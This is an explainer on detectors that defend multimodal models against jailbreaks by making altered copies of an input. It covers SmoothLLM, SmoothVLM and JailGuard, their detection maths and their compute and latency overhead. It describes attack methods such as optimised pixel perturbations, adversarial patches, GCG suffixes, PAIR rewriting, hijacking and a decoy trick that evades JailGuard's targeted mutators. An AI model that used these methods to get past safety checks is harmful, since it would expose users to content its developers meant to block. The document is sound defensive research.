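# Inference overhead of input-mutation defences against multimodal jailbreaks

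## What are multimodal jailbreaks, and where does a defence add work?

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as input. People use them to ask questions about photographs, charts and scanned documents. Developers train these models to refuse certain harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that an attacker designs to make the model answer anyway.

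Input-mutation defences are one family of jailbreak detectors. They make several altered copies of a request, called variants, run the model on each, and treat the request as an attack if the answers are inconsistent. They don't require retraining the model, but they add inference overhead, meaning extra time, computation, memory or money, to every request, including harmless ones. The amount of overhead depends on what a multimodal model does between receiving a picture and finishing its answer.

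### How an image reaches the language model

Models that take images and return text typically have an image encoder, a pre-trained language model and an interface between them (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*). The encoder is a neural network that cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. The interface, usually a small network called a projector, converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form as the language model's representations of pieces of words. The visual tokens then become part of the input sequence, next to the tokens of the user's question.

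LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 used in many jailbreak experiments, works on images of 336×336 pixels. Its encoder divides each image into 24×24 patches, each 14 pixels wide, which gives the 576 visual tokens reported in *A Matter of Stages* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In other models, the number of visual tokens grows with the size of the image. Qwen2-VL produces 73 from an image of 224×224 pixels and over 1,000 from one of 896×896, according to *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

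Commercial models use a similar number of tokens per image. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra divides a 1024×1024-pixel image into 1,024 patches of 32×32 pixels, which OpenAI bills as 1,229 tokens. Anthropic counts one visual token per 28×28-pixel block, or 1,369 for the same image. Google lists a default of about 1,120 tokens per image for its Gemini 3 models. A one-line question adds perhaps twenty tokens, so the image makes up nearly all of the input. A defence that alters the image therefore has to send nearly all of the input through the model again.

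### Two kinds of image jailbreak

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts image jailbreaks into two kinds. In the first, the attacker uses an optimisation procedure to find pixel changes that people barely notice but that make a harmful answer more likely. This normally requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal values. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection, because attackers can develop an attack on a similar model and then transfer it to the real target (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*).

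In the second kind of jailbreak, the harmful content is visible to a person looking at the image. The image either contains the harmful request as legible text or shows a related scene with harmful text in it, while the typed question can look harmless. The attacker needs only black-box access, since the attack requires just sending inputs and reading the answers.

Xu and colleagues note that software for reading text in images can catch openly written attacks but fails on optimised ones. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the text and the image each look benign and only their combination triggers the harmful behaviour. Checking only the text or only the image can miss these attacks.

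### Why a picture weakens safety training

Adding a harmless image to a malicious question can make a model more likely to answer unsafely. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues gave three open models 1,110 malicious questions, each with a harmless picture that the question did not need. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered unsafely in 61.53% of cases with the picture, 56.87% with a blank image in its place, and 1.91% with no image. Most of the increase therefore came from the presence of an image, whatever it showed.

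The gap was much narrower (21.52% with the picture and 12.73% without) on a second set of questions, which used jailbreak prompts that people had already written for text models. Another language model judged the responses and treated "safe" as equivalent to a refusal. These are also small open models of an earlier generation, so the direction of the effect is useful, but the percentages are a poor guide to a commercial system of 2026.

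Liu and colleagues attribute this to how developers build multimodal models. The language model learned to refuse from text, and the image encoder was trained separately. Visual tokens push the model's internal values away from the region where it learned to refuse. When they pushed the values back while the model was answering, the rate of unsafe answers to these questions fell to as low as 3.15%, or lower in some variations, without retraining.

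Two papers offer other explanations. *MMAligner* (2026) presents evidence that the safety mechanism learned from text stays active on multimodal inputs, which counts against the idea that an image simply moves the model out of that mechanism's reach. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026), a study of Qwen2-VL, attributes the failure to dilution, in which the many visual features obscure the signs of risk in the text. The three accounts disagree about the mechanism, but in all of them the language model retains its safety knowledge. An input-mutation defence depends on this. If vision training had erased the refusals altogether, running the model more often would mostly produce more harmful answers that agree with one another.

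### One request, from picture to answer

When a user sends LLaVA-1.5-7B a photograph and a question, the encoder processes the photograph first. *Modality Inflation* (2025) reports that this stage takes about 12 milliseconds for LLaVA-1.5. The language model then works in two stages.

The first is prefill, in which the model processes all visual and text tokens together in a single forward pass (one run through the network). In every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, and stores them in the key-value cache so it can look up information about earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Prefill also produces the first token of the answer.

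In the second stage, decoding, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each. It reuses the cached keys and values for the picture and the question instead of recomputing them, and adds each new token's key and value to the cache. A 200-token answer therefore takes one large forward pass and 199 small ones.

The cache takes up memory roughly in proportion to

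2 × layers × tokens × vector length × bytes per number,

a formula that Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models*, give with a further factor for models that share keys and values to save space. LLaVA-1.5-7B does not share them. It has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes per number the cache needs about half a megabyte per token, or some 300 megabytes for one picture. Zhang and colleagues report that a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, passes 13 gigabytes of cache when a request contains 20 images.

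The small forward passes that generate an answer take longer than their size suggests. Prefill processes many tokens in parallel, which keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy. A decoding step produces one token and spends most of its time fetching all the model's weights from memory. Zhan and colleagues timed five models of one to four billion parameters on a laptop graphics card and found that an output token took 11 to 39 times as long as an input token. At the rates they fitted for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 300 input tokens take about 0.2 seconds and a 200-token answer takes about 1.6 seconds. Decoding accounted for 86 to 97% of the energy.

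Decoding can also dominate on server hardware. Sun and colleagues ran each stage on its own graphics processor and sent Qwen3-VL-8B four requests per second. The encoding processor was busy 6.7% of the time, the prefill processor 21.3%, and the decoding processor almost all of the time. Prefill can dominate instead when images are large and answers are short. In *Modality Inflation*, with the answer held to 32 tokens, prefill dominated the latency, or user waiting time, of LLaVA-OneVision, which turns an image into many visual tokens. Encoding and prefill determine how long a user waits for the first word, and decoding determines most of the remaining wait when the answer is long.

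Serving systems already commonly save computation through prefix caching, which *Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference* (2026) describes as reusing the key-value cache when two requests begin with an identical sequence. Rotating an image by a few degrees changes the sequence, so the system can reuse the cache only for what came before the image, such as the operator's standing instructions, and has to compute the rest afresh.

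### Where a defence can act

*GUARD-SLM* (2026) classifies inference-time defences by whether they protect the input, the execution or the finished output. When measuring overhead, it helps to add a fourth category for running the model again, because that adds a very different amount of computation.

- **Before the model.** The operator checks or cleans the input once. Purification, for example, removes noise from an image before the model reads it. The user waits a little longer for the first word, and the model still writes only one answer.
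- **Inside the model.** A detector can inspect internal values that prefill computes anyway, so the added work can be very small. The operator needs white-box access, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.
- **On the answer.** A guard model, a separate model that judges whether content is unsafe, can read what the first model wrote. By then the decoding cost is already sunk. The user either waits for the verdict or sees text that the guard model has not yet cleared.
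- **By running it again.** Each variant with an altered picture needs its own encoding and prefill, and its own decoding as well if the detector compares whole answers.

Chen and colleagues' survey places "variant-consistency" detection at the perception layer, among the checks on inputs. This placement fairly describes what such a detector looks for, but it doesn't show that the operator may have to generate several complete answers to check one input.

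### Counting hits and false alarms

Judging the benefit of the extra work requires a few standard measures. In an invented example, a detector receives 1,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are attacks, here 90 out of 135, or about 67%.

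Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If the same 100 attacks arrive with 99,900 harmless requests, the same detector raises 4,995 false alarms and its precision falls below 2%, while its recall and false positive rate are unchanged. Test sets often contain about as many attacks as harmless inputs. No operator should expect that mix in real traffic, so high precision on such a set means little for a public service.

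Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which an input counts as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Xu and colleagues set theirs so that 95% of clean images pass, a false positive rate of about 5%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input (ties count half), so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But an operator has to run at one threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

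Attack success rate is the share of attacks that still obtain harmful content. In the example, ten attacks got past the detector. If the model refuses four of them, six succeed, and the attack success rate is 6%. A low rate may therefore be due more to the model's refusals than to the detector. The rate also depends on who or what decides that an answer is harmful. A system that refused every request would score 0%, so the rate should be reported with a false positive rate.

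### Why a small change might expose an attack

The idea behind input-mutation defences is older than multimodal models. Researchers already defended image classifiers with random smoothing, which, as Li and colleagues summarise it, adds random noise to an input and averages the predictions so that small malicious changes have less effect. An optimised image jailbreak seems vulnerable to the same treatment because it depends on the combined values of many pixels, which a slight blur or rotation disrupts. An ordinary photograph remains recognisable after either change.

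Xu and colleagues offer some direct support. They paired each of five optimised and five clean images with 40 harmful questions, then used LLaVA's encoders to measure how close image and question were in meaning as a program gradually removed noise from the image. The optimised images moved steadily away from the questions, while the clean images moved less. Ten images are a small sample, and the denoised attacks still jailbroke the model on a significant number of questions. This reasoning is harder to apply to attacks written as readable text in the image, because a sentence that stays legible after a mild blur keeps its meaning.

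So a small change cannot be relied on to disarm an attack, but it may still reveal one. JailGuard, a 2023 detector, treats a request as a probable attack if an alteration that would leave an ordinary request intact greatly changes the model's answer.

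## How do altered copies of an input reveal an attack?

Input-mutation defences build on randomised smoothing, a defence for image classifiers. A classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list. The smoothed version labels many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how much protection this gives. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. An attacker cannot change the smoothed label with any pixel change smaller than

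R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ is 0.5 and the two labels have probabilities of 80% and 20%, R is about 0.42. That is enough to cover an attack that shifts 1,000 pixel values by about 3 levels each, out of 255. The random noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against, and one way to see the method is that the noise drowns them out.

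The theorem holds for any classifier, including a neural network of any size. But nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for such a network, so the operator has to estimate them from many runs. The noise also lowers the classifier's accuracy. With σ at 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 67% of ordinary test images correctly, and they could guarantee the right label against changes of size 0.5 for 49% of them.

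Language models answer in free text, so two answers to the same question rarely match word for word. A defence therefore has to reduce the answers to labels or numbers before it can compare them. SmoothLLM and SmoothVLM reduce each answer to a yes or no and take a vote, while JailGuard measures how similar the answers are.

### SmoothLLM: a vote on altered text

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, set out to stop an attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which searches for a string of odd characters that makes a model comply when the attacker appends it to a harmful request. These strings turned out to be fragile. GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models, but random changes to 10% of the appended characters could bring the rate below 1%. (The paper's main text attributes this result to insertions and patches, while a figure caption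 attributes it to swaps.)

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and alters q% of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite one continuous patch. It alters the whole prompt because the operator doesn't know where the attack string is, or whether there is one. The model answers every copy, and a judge, such as a keyword check or another language model, marks each answer as harmful or not. SmoothLLM then returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority, so the user receives a harmful answer if more than half of them are harmful.

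Suppose that each altered copy independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability α. The chance that the vote returns a safe answer is then

Σ C(N,t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N,t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With nine copies and α at 80%, the vote is safe 98% of the time. With α at 40%, it is safe only 27% of the time, which is worse than answering a single altered copy. Voting strengthens whichever outcome is already more likely, so it only helps if the alterations defeat the attack more often than not.

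To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning it fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. This is a reasonable simplification for GCG. With 10% of characters swapped, two copies reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2, and more than six copies brought both rates below 1%.

Altering characters works much less well against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request in ordinary language until another complies. A few wrong letters don't hide the meaning of such a request, and SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Altering more characters would also damage harmless prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies with just 5% of characters altered lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending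 Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this an unfavourable trade-off and instead proposes transformations that preserve the prompt's meaning.

### SmoothVLM: masked pixels and what the guarantee assumes

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the vote to images with a method called SmoothVLM. It defends against adversarial patches, small rectangles of optimised pixels that an attacker places over part of an image. The researchers designed some patches to make the encoder represent the image as if it showed something harmful, such as a bomb, and others to push the model directly towards harmful text.

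Researchers altered some of the pixels inside patches that had already fooled LLaVA-1.5. Masking sets a pixel to zero, swapping exchanges its colour channels, and replacing gives it a random colour. Masking worked most consistently and reduced the attack success rate to around 5%.

The operator doesn't know where a patch is, so SmoothVLM masks a random share of the pixels across the picture. It makes N masked copies, has the model answer each one, and takes a majority vote on whether the answers fulfil the attacker's goal. It then returns an answer from the majority, which ideally describes the original picture as if the patch were not there. With ten copies, Sun and colleagues report attack success rates below 5%. They used another language model as the judge, which by their definition compares each answer with the attacker's target output. A real operator would not normally know that output.

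Sun and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability that the defence works. It rests on several assumptions:

- If at least a share q of the patch's pixels is masked, the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Masking the rest of the picture lowers that probability by at most μ.
- Each pixel has the same independent chance p of being masked, and each copy gets its own random mask.

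Under these assumptions, the chance α that one copy defeats the attack is at least (1 − ε − μ) times the chance that the mask covers enough of the patch. SmoothLLM's voting formula then gives the chance of defeating the attack with N copies.

For example, suppose a 30×30-pixel patch stops working once 10% of it is masked, and ε and μ are both 5%. If the operator masks 15% of the picture, almost every mask covers enough of the patch, so α is at least about 90% and ten copies give a guarantee above 99.9%. If the operator masks only 10%, about half of the masks cover too little of the patch, and the guarantee drops to slightly above 50%.

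This is a weaker kind of guarantee than Cohen and colleagues' theorem, where the operator can estimate every quantity by running the classifier on the input. In SmoothVLM, ε and μ describe how attacks behave, and an operator cannot measure them for an unseen patch. Sun and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, by including random masking in the procedure that optimises the patch. It rarely succeeded, which supports the assumptions for that procedure, but a better one could still violate them. Sun and colleagues also state that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to pixel changes spread over the whole image instead of confined to a patch.

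### JailGuard's algorithm

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2023; journal version 2025) replaces the vote with a measure of how much the answers differ. This method doesn't need to know what the attacker wants, so it also applies to hijacking, in which hidden instructions make a system do a different task from the one its user intended. The resulting answer can look harmless, such as "not spam" from a spam filter.

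The detector works as follows:

1. It makes N variants of the input, eight by default.
2. It runs the model on every variant and collects the answers.
3. It converts each answer into a vector V by averaging the vectors that a small language-processing library, spaCy, assigns to its words.
4. It calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, S(i,j) = (Vᵢ · Vⱼ) / (‖Vᵢ‖ ‖Vⱼ‖), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The results form an N×N matrix, S.
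5. It divides each row of S by its sum. Row i becomes a distribution Qᵢ, a list of N shares that add up to 1 and describe how answer i relates to all the answers.
6. It calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between every two rows, D(i,j) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) × log[Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)]. This is zero when two rows are identical and grows as they move apart.
7. It flags the input as an attack if any value of D reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

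Two answers that agree have nearly the same pattern of similarities to the other answers, so the divergence between their rows is close to zero. An answer that differs from the others has a different pattern, so the divergence between its row and theirs is large. The divergence usually differs by direction, so the detector checks both D(i,j) and D(j,i).

Averaging word vectors ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. However, using BERT, a neural network that takes context into account, made little difference. In a test on 1,000 text inputs, the average accuracy of eight mutators was 81.70% with the default vectors and 80.20% with BERT. Replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a simpler squared difference between rows of S lowered average accuracy from 80.40% to 78.20%.

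### An example with three answers

Suppose an attacker sends a jailbreak image and JailGuard makes three variants. The model complies with two of them, and its answers, A and B, have a similarity of 0.98. It refuses the third, and this refusal, C, has a similarity of 0.60 to both A and B.

| Answer | Similarity to A, B, C | Sum | Row after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.98, 0.60 | 2.58 | 0.388, 0.380, 0.233 |
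| B | 0.98, 1, 0.60 | 2.58 | 0.380, 0.388, 0.233 |
| C | 0.60, 0.60, 1 | 2.20 | 0.273, 0.273, 0.455 |

The divergence between A and B is only about 0.0002. Between C and A, using natural logarithms, it is

0.273 × log(0.273/0.388) + 0.273 × log(0.273/0.380) + 0.455 × log(0.455/0.233) ≈ 0.12.

In the other direction, from A to C, the divergence is about 0.11. The largest divergence is nearly five times the image threshold, so JailGuard flags the input. If every pair of answers had a similarity of 0.95, the largest divergence would be about 0.001 and the input would pass.

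With three answers, a single differing answer pushes the divergence past the image threshold once its similarity to the others falls to about 0.79. Adding more answers weakens the effect because each one makes up a smaller share of its row. If seven answers agreed at 0.98 and one refusal had a similarity of 0.60 to all of them, the largest divergence would be about 0.06. This is still enough to flag the input, but a threshold chosen for eight variants is not equally strict when the operator uses three.

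In Zhang and colleagues' examples, two text attacks on GPT-3.5 produced divergences of 1.12 and 0.22, and an image attack on MiniGPT-4, an open multimodal model from 2023, produced 0.05. A harmless request for code to imitate a "fake chatbot", which some other detectors blocked because of its wording, produced divergences between 0.002 and 0.013.

### When every answer is a refusal

If the alterations disable the attack in every variant, the model refuses every time. Because the refusals resemble one another, the divergence is close to zero, and the detector would let the original attack through. JailGuard therefore also flags an input whenever every answer contains a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", regardless of the divergence.

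This rule also flags harmful requests that use no jailbreak, which matters little because the model would have refused them anyway. It likewise flags harmless questions that the model is overcautious about.

No corresponding rule covers an attack that succeeds on every variant. The harmful answers are consistent with one another, so the input passes. Zhang and colleagues found that the attacks that evaded all the mutators in their default mix were mainly milder requests near the limit of what the model refuses. One was a request on behalf of a story writer for ways a character might carry valuables across a border unnoticed. The model tended to treat it as an ordinary question, so altering the wording was unlikely to trigger a refusal.

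### The 18 mutators

JailGuard has eight mutators for text and ten for images. Four of the text mutators randomly replace characters, insert a mask marker, delete characters or add punctuation. A fifth substitutes synonyms, and a sixth translates the prompt into a random language and back.

The remaining two text mutators, targeted replacement and targeted insertion, focus on the most repetitive parts of the prompt. Many jailbreaks set up a long role-play and keep repeating a character's name, which appeared 19 times in one example. The targeted mutators count how often each word occurs, pick the three sentences whose words have the highest total count, and alter the text characters in those sentences at five times the usual rate. An attacker who knows this can add harmless text full of repeated words as a decoy. In a test on 200 attacks, this lowered the detection accuracy of targeted replacement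 from 90% to 84% and of targeted insertion from 84% to 82.5%.

The ten image mutators fall into three groups:

- Geometric mutators move pixels without changing their values. They flip the image horizontally or vertically, rotate it by up to 180 degrees, or crop and resize it.
- A region mutator places a small black mask at a random position.
- Photometric mutators change pixel values. They blur the image, convert it to greyscale, vary its brightness and hue, invert its brightest values (solarisation), or reduce the number of levels in each colour channel (posterisation).

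Blur and posterisation can disrupt optimised attacks, and rotation can also affect attacks that rely on text being readable in a particular orientation. No single mutator suits every attack, so by default JailGuard picks one at random for each variant. For images, it chooses rotation with probability 0.34, blur with 0.45 and posterisation with 0.21. For text, it chooses targeted insertion with probability 0.52, and punctuation insertion and translation with 0.24 each.

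Zhang and colleagues used an optimisation tool to search for these probabilities on 70% of their data. They also chose the thresholds on a 70% sample but reported the main results for the whole dataset, so the accuracy figures include inputs used to tune the detector. They advise operators to retune these settings for their own model.

Mixing mutators also causes some mistakes. Most of the default mix's errors occurred on inputs that one of its mutators alone would have classified correctly. Two copies of a harmless input can produce more varied answers when they are altered in different ways than when they are altered in the same way. Rotation is especially risky for questions about direction, such as which way an arrow points, because it changes the correct answer.

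### Voting compared with divergence

Zhang and colleagues tested what each part of JailGuard contributes with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component at a time. They used only text inputs, consisting of 4,000 attacks that had worked on the undefended model and 6,000 harmless requests. One version kept JailGuard's variants but replaced the divergence with SmoothLLM's vote and a search for refusal keywords. Another checked a single randomly chosen answer for refusal keywords. A third kept the divergence but made the variants with SmoothLLM's character swaps. The false positive rates in the table were calculated from the published precision and recall.

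| Variants | How the answers are used | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard's mix | Divergence | 86.14% | 86.10% | 14% |
| JailGuard's mix | Vote, then refusal keywords | 73.82% | 41.80% | 5% |
| JailGuard's mix | One random answer, refusal keywords | 72.64% | 40.45% | 6% |
| SmoothLLM's swaps | Divergence | 72.32% | 84.48% | 36% |

The divergence version catches about twice as many attacks as the vote, but it also flags nearly three times as many harmless requests. Both differences follow from how the methods treat a single unusual answer. With nine variants again, each with a 40% chance of defeating the attack, a vote returns a safe answer 27% of the time, whereas at least one variant produces a refusal 99% of the time. One refusal is enough for the divergence test to detect the attack if it differs enough from the other answers. In one of Zhang and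 colleagues' cases, SmoothLLM altered eight copies of a jailbreak and the model refused only one of them, so the other seven answers won the vote. JailGuard detected the same attack.

The same sensitivity also causes false positives on harmless requests. If each variant of an ordinary question has a 2% chance of producing an answer that crosses the threshold, nine variants will produce at least one such answer 17% of the time, whereas a vote would almost never flag the question. Requests with no single right answer are affected most. "Suggest some names for a friendly group in telegram" gets different names every time, even without any alteration, and Zhang and colleagues identify such prompts as the main cause of JailGuard's false positives.

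The ablation probably makes voting look weaker against jailbreaks than it is. Half of the attacks in the text dataset are hijackings, which generally don't lead to refusals even when they fail, so searching for refusal keywords will almost never detect them. A keyword detector that caught every jailbreak but missed every hijacking would have a recall of 50%, not far above the vote's 41.80%. SmoothLLM's insertion method detected 90.32% of the attacks from the jailbreak generator GPTFuzz, but only 62.80% of those in another set, Jailbroken. Part of JailGuard's advantage therefore comes from comparing meanings instead of looking for refusals, and the ablation doesn't separate this from the effect of dropping the vote.

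The divergence test also depends on alterations that leave harmless requests intact. SmoothLLM's swaps changed 10% of all characters, which was enough to disturb the answers to ordinary questions too. Combining these swaps with the divergence test caused false alarms on more than a third of harmless requests. The combination was slightly less accurate than SmoothLLM's own vote with the same swaps, which reached 74.33%.

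## How much computation do the altered copies add?

By default, JailGuard has the model generate eight answers before the user sees one. Published times for this check range from one or two seconds to more than five minutes. They vary mainly with the model, the length of its answers and whether the hardware generates the answers one at a time or together.

### The 2024 timings

In 2024, Xu and colleagues timed JailGuard against CIDER, their own detector, which removes noise from an image and checks whether its meaning moves away from the question. They gave each of five models one image and one question, let it write up to 300 tokens, and recorded the time with no defence, with CIDER and with JailGuard. Four of the models are open, and the fifth, GPT-4V, is an OpenAI model they accessed over the internet. Each ratio in brackets is the time divided by the undefended time.

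| Model | No defence | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.39 s | 7.41 s (1.16×) | 53.21 s (8.33×) |
| InstructBLIP | 5.46 s | 6.48 s (1.19×) | 47.83 s (8.76×) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.00 s | 38.02 s (1.03×) | 313.78 s (8.48×) |
| Qwen-VL | 6.02 s | 7.04 s (1.17×) | 48.48 s (8.05×) |
| GPT-4V | 7.55 s | 8.57 s (1.14×) | 61.04 s (8.08×) |

Xu and colleagues print ratios for CIDER, such as 1.13 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.22 for InstructBLIP, that differ by at most 0.03 from those calculated from their own times. These errors don't affect the comparison.

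CIDER adds 1.02 seconds in every row. It does the same work whichever model it protects, so a nearly constant delay makes sense. But the delay is identical to the hundredth of a second, even for a model on someone else's servers, which suggests that Xu and colleagues measured CIDER once and added the result to each undefended time.

The time JailGuard adds grows with the model's own answer time. It adds 42 seconds to an InstructBLIP answer and 277 seconds to a MiniGPT-4 answer, but the total stays between 8 and 9 times the answer time without JailGuard. This would be expected if the model answered eight variants one after another and then, for inputs that passed, the original. This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues don't state the number of variants, the hardware or the batch size. The GPT-4V row supports it, because eight simultaneous requests to OpenAI would probably have taken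 little longer than one.

The differences between the ratios also loosely fit this reading. When Xu and colleagues compared attack success rates, they had the model refuse every input that JailGuard flagged and answer the original version of the rest. If they timed the same procedure, the ratio should be 8 plus the fraction of inputs that passed. JailGuard flagged 94% of the attacks on GPT-4V and 32.25% of those on InstructBLIP, which implies ratios of 8.06 and 8.68, close to the measured 8.08 and 8.76. For the other three models, the implied and measured ratios differ by 0.2 to 0.3, which ordinary variation in answer length could explain.

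### JailGuard's own figures

Zhang and colleagues give a much shorter time. In their records, the model took one to two seconds on average to answer one variant and used 450 paid tokens. They reason that a developer with direct access to the model could process all eight variants in a single batch, so checking a prompt would still take about one to two seconds. It would use 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, or about $0.01 at GPT-3.5 prices.

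The batched time appears to be a projection, because Zhang and colleagues say they simulated batching with multiple calls to the model's API and report no timing of a real batch. The time and token figures also probably describe GPT-3.5 reading text, since MiniGPT-4, their image model, ran on their own hardware and used no paid tokens.

In a memory estimate using MiniGPT-4, the model occupies 15.68 GB, and each image with its instruction adds 0.49 GB. Eight variants add 3.95 GB, or 25.2% of the model's own memory.

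Batching explains only part of the gap between Zhang and colleagues' one to two seconds and the 53.21 seconds that Xu and colleagues measured on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The times differ by a factor of about 27 to 53, and running eight variants together instead of in turn can account for a factor of 8 at most. That leaves a factor of roughly 3 to 7, which is about how much longer one undefended LLaVA answer took (6.39 seconds) than one of Zhang and colleagues' answers. The remaining difference therefore comes from some mix of model, hardware and answer length rather than from JailGuard, and the two papers don't give enough detail to separate those three effects.

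MiniGPT-4 took 37 seconds to produce one answer in Xu and colleagues' set-up, so even running eight copies in parallel with no slowdown would have taken about that long. Zhang and colleagues' time is for a text model and their memory figure is for an image model, so an operator can't expect both to hold for one system.

At a cent per request, a service with a million requests a day would pay about $10,000 a day for the check, nearly all of it on harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues recommend running the variants on the protected model itself, so the check costs more when that model is more expensive. They note that GPT-4o already cost more than twice as much as GPT-3.5. Their own experiments used over 500 million paid tokens, and they tested up to 32 variants on only 1,000 text inputs and 200 image inputs because the full dataset would have required billions of tokens.

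Images raise the token count further. At 1,229 tokens per image, GPT-6 Astra would use about 12,700 extra tokens for eight variants, each with a 60-token question and a 300-token answer, which is over three times Zhang and colleagues' figure.

### Counting the operations

A simple model of the computation uses five counts: weights in the language model (P), visual tokens (V), text tokens in the request (T), tokens in the answer (L) and variants (N).

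When a token passes through the network, the model uses nearly every weight once, for one multiplication and one addition. Each token therefore costs about 2P operations, whether the model is reading it or writing it. Because of the key-value cache, each token counts only once, and one answer costs about

2P × (V + T + L).

For example, an image of 576 visual tokens, a question of 60 tokens and an answer of 300 tokens add up to 936 tokens. A model with 7 billion weights uses 14 billion operations per token, so the total is 1.3 × 10¹³ operations.

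This estimate leaves out two smaller sources of computation. Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, adds a little under 2% at this length. An image encoder with 300 million weights, about the size of LLaVA-1.5's, adds about 3%. The model repeats both for every altered image, so including them barely changes the ratio of defended to undefended computation.

If the operator runs N variants and then answers the original, the cost is

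2P × (N + 1) × (V + T + L).

With eight variants, a request that passes the check takes nine times the computation it would take without the defence, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. A flagged request takes eight times the undefended amount, because the model never answers the original. Most requests to a public service are harmless and pass, so nine is the better estimate for its traffic.

The formula assumes that the answers to the variants are as long as the answer to the original, which is reasonable for harmless requests. For attacks, some variants may produce a short refusal and so take less computation. In this example, the image accounts for 62% of the operations and the answer for 32%.

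### What a batch saves

The number of operations is a poor predictor of waiting time, because decoding speed depends mainly on fetching weights from memory. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-weight model fetches 14 GB for every token it writes. When it writes eight answers together, it fetches the weights once per step and uses them for all eight. The arithmetic increases eightfold, but most of the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

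The table below shows this calculation for a processor that reads 2 terabytes per second from memory and performs 300 trillion operations per second, roughly an Nvidia A100. The results are best cases for the language model alone, with no other users, so real systems are slower.

| Schedule | Operations | First word after | Full answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 0.03 s | 2.2 s |
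| Eight variants in turn, then the original | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 17.6 s | 19.7 s |
| Eight variants in one batch, then the original | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 s | 5.0 s |
| All nine in one batch | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 s | 2.9 s |

Batching doesn't change the number of operations, but it reduces the total waiting time from nine times the undefended time to 2.3 times, or to 1.3 times if the original input is included in the batch. The batch of eight takes a little longer than a single answer because the model processes eight images and, at every step, fetches eight key-value caches.

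Those caches also account for the extra memory. At about half a megabyte per token, 936 tokens take 0.49 GB, and eight variants take 3.9 GB. This is almost what Zhang and colleagues report for MiniGPT-4, but the match is partly luck because the two models turn an image into different numbers of visual tokens.

JailGuard lengthens the wait for the first word far more than the wait for the full answer. Chat services normally show each word as the model writes it, so without the defence a user can start reading as soon as prefill ends. JailGuard compares complete answers, so the operator can't show anything until the longest of the eight is finished. In this example, the wait for the first word is about a hundred times longer than it would be without the defence, even with perfect batching.

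In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of defences for text models, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) observed the same effect with guard models. A guard model consistently caused more delay when it checked finished answers than when it checked prompts.

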